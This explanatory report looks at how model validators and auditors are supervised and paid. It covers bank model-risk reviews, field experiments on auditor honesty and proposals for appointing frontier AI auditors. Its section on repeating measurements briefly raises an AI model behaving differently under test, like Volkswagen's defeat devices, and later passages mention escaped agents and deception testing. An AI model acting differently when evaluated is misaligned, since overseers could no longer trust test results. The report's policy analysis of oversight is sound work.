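A validator's finding is of little use until someone confirms that the problem has been fixed. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up on Safety and* (2026) covers this confirmation at banks with more than $100 billion in assets, though for supervisors' findings in general rather than findings about models.

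The inspector general picked 15 findings by hand. Six came from reviews that compared several banks. After the bank sent evidence of its repairs, supervisors took several months to close five of these and about six weeks to close the sixth. The delays arose mainly because staff waited for the next annual review before finishing their checks. Three groups also had to coordinate before closing a finding. The banks may have caused some of the delay, since supervisors said they often had to ask for more information. Of the nine findings that concerned a single bank, six were still open, and the three closed ones showed no pattern.

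If a repair has not worked, the bank can keep running the risk for months while its managers believe they have dealt with it. Supervisors also could not easily see how long confirmation was taking. When a senior officer asked for the time between submission and confirmation, staff had to collect the figures by hand.

The inspector general made no recommendations because the Federal Reserve had already changed its approach. Since October 2025, its supervisors have confirmed fixes themselves only at banks whose internal audit department is rated unsatisfactory. At other banks, they read the internal auditors' work to check its completeness and quality. This will probably be quicker, but more now depends on the rating, and supervisors review internal audit only about once every three years. The inspector general suggested that the Federal Reserve consider reviewing it more often.

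### Similar defects in Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lets many of them calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30 per cent of them as high severity.

The project included a review of how 55 banks governed their credit models. It found 45 outright breaches of the rules, 14 of them on internal validation, more than on any other topic. The ECB also counted 639 milder departures from its expectations, 88 of them on validation. Banks often lacked suitable tests or numerical thresholds, for instance in back-testing, and some had not made their validators properly independent. Inspectors also looked at models of counterparty credit risk, the risk that the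 other side of a financial contract fails to pay. Every investigation of these models produced at least one finding on validation or governance, and in 60 per cent of them such findings were of high severity.

The ECB nevertheless concluded that banks could go on using their models, in some cases with restrictions. It acknowledged that some findings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or earlier guidance was unclear, so the high number of findings does not prove that validators widely missed obvious faults. The ECB expected the restrictions it imposed and the model changes it approved to raise the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent of the amount the models covered. The banks' own validators had missed many of the underlying faults, had failed to get them fixed, or had understood the rules differently.

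The number of findings is a poor guide to how bad a model is. *Severity over quantity* (Beyer and Kund) examines 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 after which supervisors imposed a restriction that raised a bank's capital requirement. The number of defects did not significantly explain the size of the increase, but their severity explained nearly all of it. The severe defects mostly concerned how banks handled the data that went into their models. A single serious finding about data can therefore matter far more than 30 minor findings, even though a validation report with 30 findings may look more rigorous.

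### British banks and their AI models

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its own standard, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). The standard took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. Independent validation is one of its five principles. The PRA says banks must assess themselves against the standard at least once a year and share the results with their boards.

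The PRA's published feedback is much less specific than the ECB's. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, a letter to chief executives, Gerken and Wallis (2025) told banks to prioritise fixing any shortcomings against the standard. Gerken and Wallis (2026) gave almost the same instruction in a letter with the same title. Neither letter gives the number of banks that fell short. In the 2026 letter, they also told banks not to rely solely on suppliers' assurances and to do their own testing where possible, but this concerned whether services would survive a disruption, not the accuracy of vendor models.

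In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms and presented the AI-related problems it had seen (PRA, 2025). *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025) includes a case similar to the Federal Reserve's faulty inventories, in which a bank's policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while its inventory lists some as low. Such an error can lead to a lighter review than the bank's own rules require.

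Late changes are a bigger problem with AI models that recalibrate themselves on new data. A validator may approve such a model in January and find that it behaves quite differently by June, although nobody made a change large enough to trigger a new review. The PRA said checking every six months may not be enough, and advised banks to track small changes that add up. It also suggested having a fallback model ready in case performance worsens too fast to repair.

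Two of its other warnings apply even to validators with plenty of time. Developers and validators often test models on cleaner data than the models will handle in use, so the results can be too optimistic. Validators also rely on tools that rank inputs by how much each contributed to a prediction. These tools assume that the inputs are unrelated, but inputs such as income and debt in a credit model usually move together. PRA researchers compared the rankings from popular tools with the true order and found that the tools could put unimportant inputs near the top, so a validator could follow the standard procedure and still misunderstand the model.

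The industry's own accounts are similar but vaguer. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) met model-risk managers from ten banks and building societies that month and reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation. Firms have suggested that present methods of managing model risk may not be sustainable as AI spreads, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. Consultants sell help with such problems and banks may want lighter rules, so neither account would be strong evidence without the regulator's observations.

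### What the findings cannot measure

Inspectors have repeatedly found the same few defects in institutions with money, experts and written standards. Newer validators of AI models often have less of all three, so they probably have these defects too. Nobody can calculate from these reports how often validation works, because that requires knowing how many bad models the validators received and how many of those they approved.

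The samples also limit the conclusions that can be drawn. In 2015 the inspector general chose about 16 per cent of the main stress-test models, favouring risky ones and those with serious findings, and in 2026 warned that the results could not be generalised. The ECB's coverage was far better, with nearly all the large banks that used internal models, but for credit risk it chose the most important models. Its inspectors also measured compliance with rules. A model can break a rule and still predict well, and the vendor model that nobody tested in 2014 may have done so.

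An outsider can still check a validation for these defects, because most of them leave traces in documents. Inspectors found some of the traces below, and the rest are inferences from how the defects arise. Each trace may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions, not proof of a defect.

| Defect | Trace in the documents |
|---|---|
| Too few reviewers or too little time | All reviews fall within the same few weeks; reviewers have other full-time jobs; the list of overdue reviews grows |
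| Dependence on a few specialists | The same name is on a model's reports every year, and there is no list of who could take over |
| No feedback to reviewers | Appraisals do not mention validation work, or the unit has ratings that it never sent to reviewers |
| Late change without validation | The model's last change is more recent than the validation report, and only the development side approved it |
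| Small changes that add up | The change log has many "minor" entries and no new test of the whole model |
| Incomplete inventory | Fields are blank, two lists disagree, or a model's risk rating contradicts the bank's policy |
| Use before validation | The date of first use is earlier than the first validation report, and user documents contain no warning |
| Unreported limitations | The limitations section is blank, but emails or access logs show that data arrived late |
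| Untested vendor model | The model's documentation names a bought component for which the validation report has no test results |
| Weak tests | The report calls performance "acceptable" without a threshold set in advance, or used only clean data |
| Findings that nobody follows up | Findings are scattered through meeting minutes, without an owner or a due date |
| Slow confirmation of repairs | Months pass between the evidence of a repair and the decision to close the finding |

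## How reporting lines and payment affect what a validator reports

A bank has to decide whom its validators report to and who sets their pay, even if it hires more of them and gives them more time. American bank supervisors have changed their advice on how much reporting lines and pay matter.

### Structure or rigour

In the attachment to SR 11-7, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and OCC expected that validators would criticise a model more freely if they were well separated from its developers. The agencies suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. They also said validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings higher up, and should report to someone with enough standing to get problems fixed.

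In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". They still ask for some independence and mention conflicts of interest, such as when development and validation groups have different incentives. But they dropped the advice on validators' pay and on giving them explicit authority to challenge. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, calls this a notable shift.

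The two positions disagree mainly about what to presume when validators have no history of getting models changed. In 2011 the agencies also wrote that "independence is not an end in itself" and that examiners should judge it by actions and outcomes. An examiner could therefore have accepted validators who shared a boss with the developers, provided the validators had such a history.

The best argument for the 2026 view is that separate validators have failed repeatedly. JPMorgan's Model Review Group sat outside the trading business and still gave in, and the Federal Reserve's stress-test validators were separate from the developers but short of time. A separate reporting line is easy to set up and easy for an examiner to check, so a bank may concentrate on that and neglect the review itself. Separation can also make the review less competent. At a bank with four modellers, the person most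 likely to spot an error may be a colleague who works beside the developer.

According to Orrick, industry feedback and recent OCC comments suggested that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for community banks. The firm now suggests that banks revisit their internal policies, including those on structural independence. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

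One reason to examine a validator's reporting line and pay is that rigour is hard to observe. A validator decides how long to look for faults and whether to believe an innocent explanation, and there is no record of the tests they didn't think of. An examiner can find out early who sets the validator's bonus, but may learn only after a loss whether the review was any good. Rigour also depends partly on incentives. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and a reviewer whose boss gains from the result is in much the same position.

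The American Banker column criticising the new guidance, SR 26-2, cites Enron's risk committee, WorldCom's internal audit and the quality controls at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. All of these existed on paper, but their design did not let them challenge anyone. A defender of SR 26-2 could use the same examples, since having these functions did no good. Examples chosen after a collapse will not settle the matter. Observing the same validators under two different arrangements would help.

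### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how reporting lines and payment affect what auditors report about factories. They worked for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India.

Since 1996 the state had required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send the results to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

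Everyone involved thought the audit system worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a cursory review.

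The sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and made several changes there at once. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor it had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. They also introduced back-checks, in which a second party repeats a validator's measurements to check whether the first report was true. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

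In the second year the researchers added pay for accuracy. They calculated how far each auditor's readings differed from the back-checks, and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

The old system continued at the other factories. Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran back-checks there too, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories were over the legal limit, but the back-checks showed 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

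Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80 per cent. Some auditors still cheated, or at least rounded in the factory's favour. At factories under the new system, 39 per cent of the particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

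The most useful result for the dispute about structure comes from the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund paid it and someone might check its work. Because this compares each firm with itself, differences in skill between firms cannot explain the result. When the researchers also took the back-checks into account, the comparison within firms pointed the same way but was less certain, because there were far fewer readings.

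So rigour depended heavily on who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. That counts against treating rigour and structure as alternatives, as the 2026 wording may lead banks to do. But formal separation was not enough to ensure honest reports. Gujarat's auditors had always been separate companies, subject to rotation and the threat of losing their certificates, and they had still reported what their clients wanted. The experiment did not cover salaried employees such as bank validators, but the equivalent questions for them are who can sack them and who decides their bonus.

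### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution at the factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at those under the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped these, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They thought the readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations.

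Honest reports led mainly the dirtiest factories to cut their pollution, probably because the regulator was more likely to act against them. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. When the regulator's inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in less than 10 per cent of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent.

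The researchers estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per factory, including the cost of cutting pollution, and has benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment cannot show which change produced the result, because the researchers introduced the changes together and 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. Knowing this would be useful, since back-checks alone would be much easier to introduce than a central fund.

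They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and an occasional back-check may not outweigh that benefit. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some back to the client. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

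Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the new system. First, reported pollution at factories under that system fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors probably became more honest, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else may have changed that January. Second, auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their factories, though Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative. Anyone who copies only the 20 per cent back-checks should not expect false reports to fall by 80 per cent.

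The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for people to learn how to get around a system. The researchers mention that the colleges doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Repeating a measurement on an AI model

The back-checks worked because two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar results. Some claims about AI can be checked the same way. If a developer reports that its software catches 85 per cent of sepsis cases in a given set of patient records, a second party with the same records and the same version of the software can repeat the test.

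Many other claims have no agreed measurement to repeat. When evaluators test whether a chatbot would give useful help to a criminal, the result depends on how they word the requests, how long they persist and what tools they let the chatbot use. Two honest evaluators can easily disagree, so a regulator could not conclude from the difference that either had cheated.

In a back-check, the second party can still confirm simpler facts, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests in the report, whether the saved outputs produce the published score, and whether the summary includes the worst result. This would catch invented data, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but not an evaluator who chose easy tests and ran them all honestly.

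Repeating a test also repeats its blind spots. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* recounts how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect laboratory testing and change how the car behaved. A second laboratory running the same procedure would have confirmed the first one's clean result. If an AI model might behave differently under test, the second party needs a different test, but disagreements between the two results are then harder to interpret.

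One difficulty with random assignment is that an evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems, whereas a pollution auditor can learn a factory's layout in a morning. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should probably last longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of effort, as in financial auditing.

### Inspectors who compete for drivers

A factory in Gujarat could shop around for a lenient auditor. If such shopping is the problem, auditors should be more lenient where clients have more of them to choose from. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found evidence of this in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

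The state fixes the price of a vehicle test, so stations cannot attract drivers by charging less, and most drivers want a pass. In the study, an owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the station the following year. Most stations also sell repairs, which can be worth over $2,000 a year on a single car, far more than the test fee.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a 0.07 percentage point rise in the pass rate. With 93 per cent of cars passing, about 7,000 out of 100,000 fail. One more rival means that 70 of those pass instead, or one in every hundred. The increase was larger for the first few rivals and for stations in their first year of business, which still had to win customers.

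Stations were not placed at random, and the cars they test may differ between areas with many stations and areas with few. Adjusting for mileage, model, age and area left the estimate about the same or slightly higher. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility, provide a good check because they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

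The other check compared cars whose tests were easier and harder to fake. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer, but the computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, which made faking a pass harder on the newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points on the older cars and by almost nothing on the newer ones.

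The stations did this even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Inspectors can also adapt quickly to a stricter rule. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. That looks more like altered tests than sudden repairs.

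Car inspection is only loosely comparable to AI evaluation, because a car inspector applies a legal threshold that takes minutes to check, and few AI evaluations have one. The incentives are more similar, since a developer free to pick from many auditors can avoid the one who failed its last model. Licensing more auditors could therefore make verdicts more lenient if developers still choose them. A hospital that tests software for its own use is more like the police department's garage, although the manager who bought the software may still want it to pass. The result for newer cars probably applies to AI too, since an auditor with less discretion has less room to do favours.

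### Credit raters paid by borrowers

A credit rating resembles an AI evaluation in that it is a judgment. Rating agencies estimate how likely a company is to repay its debts, and since the early 1970s companies have mostly paid for their own ratings. Investors want accurate ratings, but the companies want high ones, which let them borrow more cheaply.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating market. Then Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, to compare industries.

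Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the yields that investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was small, companies with a low "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade". The ratio was 2.2 when Fitch's share was large. A ratio of 1 would mean that the distinction gave investors no information about default.

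The paper's preferred explanation is that an agency will put up with an annoyed client today because a reputation for accuracy will earn it money later, and competition reduces those later earnings. Agencies also first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the final repayment, so they can be too generous for years before anyone can prove it.

Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew as in others, so it is unlikely that Fitch simply grew where default was harder to predict. They got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual growth with the growth predicted from its 1995 market shares. But the study is observational, and they say only that competition "most likely" weakened the incentive to be accurate.

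All three agencies charge the companies they rate, so the study does not show what would happen if investors paid. Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Strobl and Xia, who looked at companies rated both by an agency that issuers pay and by one that investors pay. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by investors and make short-term predictions that can soon be checked against events. Competition seems to do harm when reviewers compete for the favour of the party under review and feedback is slow.

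An evaluator's concern for its reputation works better as a safeguard when its claims about an AI system can be checked quickly. A hospital can compare sepsis alerts with diagnoses within days, so an auditor who vouched for a useless alarm would soon lose credibility. Reputation is weak protection against a false claim that a model will not help cause some rare disaster. Several years without such a disaster would prove little, and the developer may have replaced the model long before then.

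### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an auditor reviewing a developer's model can keep a contract worth $200,000 in profit by softening a finding to please the developer. If it reports honestly, it loses the contract. A regulator re-checks one report in ten, and each re-check has an 80 per cent chance of catching a softened finding.

The chance of getting caught is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. Shading loses money on average only if the penalty exceeds the gain from shading divided by the chance of getting caught, which here is $200,000 / 0.08, or $2.5 million. If an auditor who is caught also loses the contract, the threshold falls only to $2.3 million.

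The table shows what happens when the other numbers change.

| Situation | Gain from shading | Chance of getting caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200,000 | 8% | $2.5 million |
| Regulator re-checks one report in five | $200,000 | 16% | $1.25 million |
| Re-checks catch only 40% of shading | $200,000 | 4% | $5 million |
| Honest report carries only a 25% risk of losing the contract | $50,000 | 8% | $625,000 |
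| Same 25% risk, and one report in five re-checked | $50,000 | 16% | $312,500 |

A regulator may be unable to collect a large penalty. If a small audit firm has only $1 million to lose, the regulator would have to re-check more than a quarter of its reports to get the same effect. A ban can be a better threat than a fine. An auditor with nine other contracts of the same size would lose $1.8 million from a one-year ban, which is not quite enough, but $3.6 million from a two-year ban.

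Actual penalties can be small compared with the fees a firm earns. Promontory paid New York State little more than a quarter of what it had earned from Standard Chartered. Softening the reports may still not have been worthwhile, because the suspension also had a cost and a blunter report might not have lost the firm the whole job.

In Gujarat the largest difference in pay between accurate and inaccurate auditors was 17,500 rupees, about $350, per audit. Such a small amount could matter because the other changes had already reduced the incentive to report falsely. A factory could no longer dismiss its auditor, so the auditor had less to gain from pleasing it, though a bribe was still possible. Back-checkers with the same equipment checked one reading in five and had a good chance of noticing a false one. Auditors may also have feared losing their certificates.

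The calculation assumes that auditors know when they are shading their reports. Bazerman and co-authors, whose work Duflo and colleagues discuss, suggest that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. A fine will do little to deter auditors who sincerely believe the client's explanation. Making them less dependent on the client may help even then, which is another reason to change who appoints and pays them.

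The calculation also assumes that a re-check never accuses an honest auditor, which is often unrealistic for AI. Suppose evaluators disagree so often that a re-check would wrongly condemn 40 per cent of honest reports. With one report in ten re-checked, an honest auditor has a 4 per cent chance of a penalty and a dishonest one has an 8 per cent chance. Only the 4-percentage-point difference deters shading, so the penalty has to exceed $5 million. At that level, an honest auditor would lose an average of $200,000 per report, as much as the contract was worth. Sensible firms would turn down the work or report whatever they expected the re-checker to find. Heavy penalties therefore suit facts that a second party can establish with confidence, such as whether the auditor ran a test it claimed to have run.

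## Ways to appoint and pay an AI auditor

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once their clients stopped appointing and paying them. Most AI developers still choose their outside evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. The table lists six ways to appoint and pay an auditor. It includes what an auditor gains from being too severe, because a false alarm can delay a useful model and make people ignore the next warning. The entries on gains are mostly inferences from the incentives.

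| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Gain from leniency | Gain from excessive severity | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Repeat contracts and access | Little, except a name for toughness | Common in AI today |
| Nonprofit funded by donors | Nonprofit offers, developer agrees | Donors | Donors, by stopping the money; developer, by refusing access | Access to the next model | Attention, and gifts from people worried about AI | A few AI evaluators |
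| Verifier licensed by the state | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, by switching; the state, by revoking the licence | Repeat contracts | Protection if a model later fails | Connecticut has authorised a pilot |
| Insurer | Developer picks the insurer, which picks any auditor | Developer, through premiums | Insurer; developer, by switching insurer | More customers now, more claims later | Higher premiums, until the customer leaves | Fire, boiler and car insurers |
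| State institute | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Ministers or legislators | Political favour, or a later job with a developer | Less blame after a disaster | Britain and the United States, mostly by invitation |
| Common fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Little, unless developers control the fund | Little, unless the fund rewards alarming findings | Gujarat, for factories |

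### An auditor hired by the developer

Letting a developer hire its own auditor is the easiest scheme to start, since the developer can choose someone who already knows its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate a confidential contract with each evaluator, and sometimes nobody discloses who the evaluator was. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model, so even unpaid evaluators face pressure.

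The paper proposes keeping private auditors but restricting their ties to the companies they audit. A lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any shares they own. Auditors' pay should never depend on the audit's result. An audit firm should avoid relying on one client for a "material" part of its income, a threshold other fields often set at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees.

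The income limit is hard to meet with so few clients. If there are five frontier developers and a firm earns all its income equally from them, each supplies 20 per cent. To reduce each developer's share to 15 per cent, the firm has to earn a quarter of its income elsewhere, and to reduce it to 10 per cent, half. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

The paper also says that a fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying, but recommends none because there is little evidence about which ones work. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out, insure or promote these audits, so its support for a larger auditing industry deserves somewhat less weight. The contributors' doubts about developers paying auditors are more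 persuasive, because several of those organisations could profit from such payments.

### A nonprofit that lives on donations

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It therefore has no developer fees to lose, but it still needs the companies to give it access, and its staff have personal ties to them.

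Donors have interests too. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that a former OpenAI policy chief founded to promote outside audits, had raised $7.5 million by January. Its funders included an AI insurance company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. An insurer may want reliable audits, but it could also gain if audits became compulsory.

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may give more after a frightening report. Nothing in these sources suggests that an evaluator has exaggerated for that reason, but critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. A nonprofit can therefore be suspected both of exaggerating the risks and of favoring the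 companies.

The larger problem with donations is their scale. AVERI's target was $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. Donations on this scale can pay to examine a few important models, but probably not to audit every frontier developer continuously.

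### Verifiers with a state licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a related scheme of "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters think that private specialists understand AI better than officials do and that competition will keep their methods up to date. They also hope to build a profession outside the AI companies, which have most of the expertise now, as an August 2026 article in Fortune argued.

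The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would apply the idea to the largest American developers. It would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and was still in committee in September.

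The verifier would report at least every six months and list any limits on what it could examine. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. That would make it harder for the developer to cut awkward passages, as Deloitte's and PwC's clients did, though the verifier and developer could still bargain over an earlier draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) adds that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model.

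A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a reason to be strict, but also a reason to pad its reports, since listing every conceivable weakness is an easy way to protect itself. Two honest verifiers could also disagree about whether a developer's precautions are acceptable, because the test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

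Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues against the whole family of proposals in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), which the institute republished. Weil objects that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, so verifiers would compete to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need experts able to second-guess them. Weil argues that a government with such experts would have much less reason to hire verifiers in the first place.

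The studies of credit ratings and car inspections support the first part of this argument. The second part is weaker, because re-checking a sample of reports, as in Gujarat, takes fewer experts than writing all of them. But judgments about AI are hard to repeat, so the government would still need at least a few very good experts.

Some schemes offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for certification. California's SB 813 would have protected developers who met a private body's standards, but it failed in this year's session. Weil warns that developers with this protection will do only what certification requires. A law Connecticut passed in the spring offers weaker protection. It lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and their certificates would help a developer in court without making it immune.

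Some in the industry object that auditing rules are too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of an earlier federal draft who called its auditing regime "aggressive". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI has proposed that developers hire their own auditors without the licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, and ranks that proposal below Anthropic's and the federal draft. Fathom is not neutral, since it wrote model legislation for licensed verifiers and backed SB 813.

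### An insurer with its own money at risk

Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would charge too little and lose money on claims, while one that judged too harshly would lose the customer. The insurer could employ evaluators or hire an independent firm, which would then answer to a company that loses money when the firm's evaluations are wrong. The insurer could also require the developer to fix the problems found as a condition of cover, and reassess the developer after a major training run or a decision to publish a model's weights.

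Fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the manufacturers' customers are usually the people a bad product would hurt. A cyberattack by an AI model may hurt a company that never bought the model, so customers put less pressure on the developer.

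Insurers may also have stronger reasons than a developer to pay for safety. The Institute for Law & AI compares them to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner deciding whether to fireproof a house ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but the insurer saves money on every house the fireproofing protects.

Critics doubt that insurers can see enough of their customers' AI systems to judge them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot tell which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box".

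These complaints mostly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer covering a handful of developers could demand far more access from each, particularly if developers could not operate without insurance. Weil also argues that insurers do not need long records of losses. They covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. They can also charge more when they have little evidence, which would reward developers who make their models easier to evaluate.

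Cyber insurance is a poor precedent, though Weil cites it as an example of insurers learning to price a new risk. CSIS notes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. An insurer can stay profitable by charging everyone more, limiting what it covers and checking very little. Compulsory insurance would therefore need some rule about the quality of insurers' checks, which would bring back part of the supervision that Weil hoped to avoid.

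The hardest objection is that an insurer whose payouts are capped has too little incentive to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of insurance, and its practices create a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 million a year from the smaller accident and $1 billion from the larger. But the insurer pays at most $10 billion, so the larger accident also costs it only $10 million a year on average. Its total expected payout is $20 million a year, about 2 per cent of the expected harm. A precaution that prevented only the larger accident would be worth $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million to the insurer.

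Weil concedes most of this, writing that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The essay therefore proposes keeping public oversight of those risks, requiring insurers to disclose their assessments, and holding them accountable for false ones. Weil also replies that the same precautions, such as tighter containment during tests, often prevent both small and large accidents. That is plausible for a stolen model or an escaped agent, but less so for help with a biological weapon, where there may be few small accidents for an insurer to learn from.

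Other proposals try to put more money behind the large losses:

- Every developer could owe a share of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that rivals would then monitor one another and might set up a mutual insurer, as many large law firms have.
- Developers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* says regulators could make these a condition of a licence.
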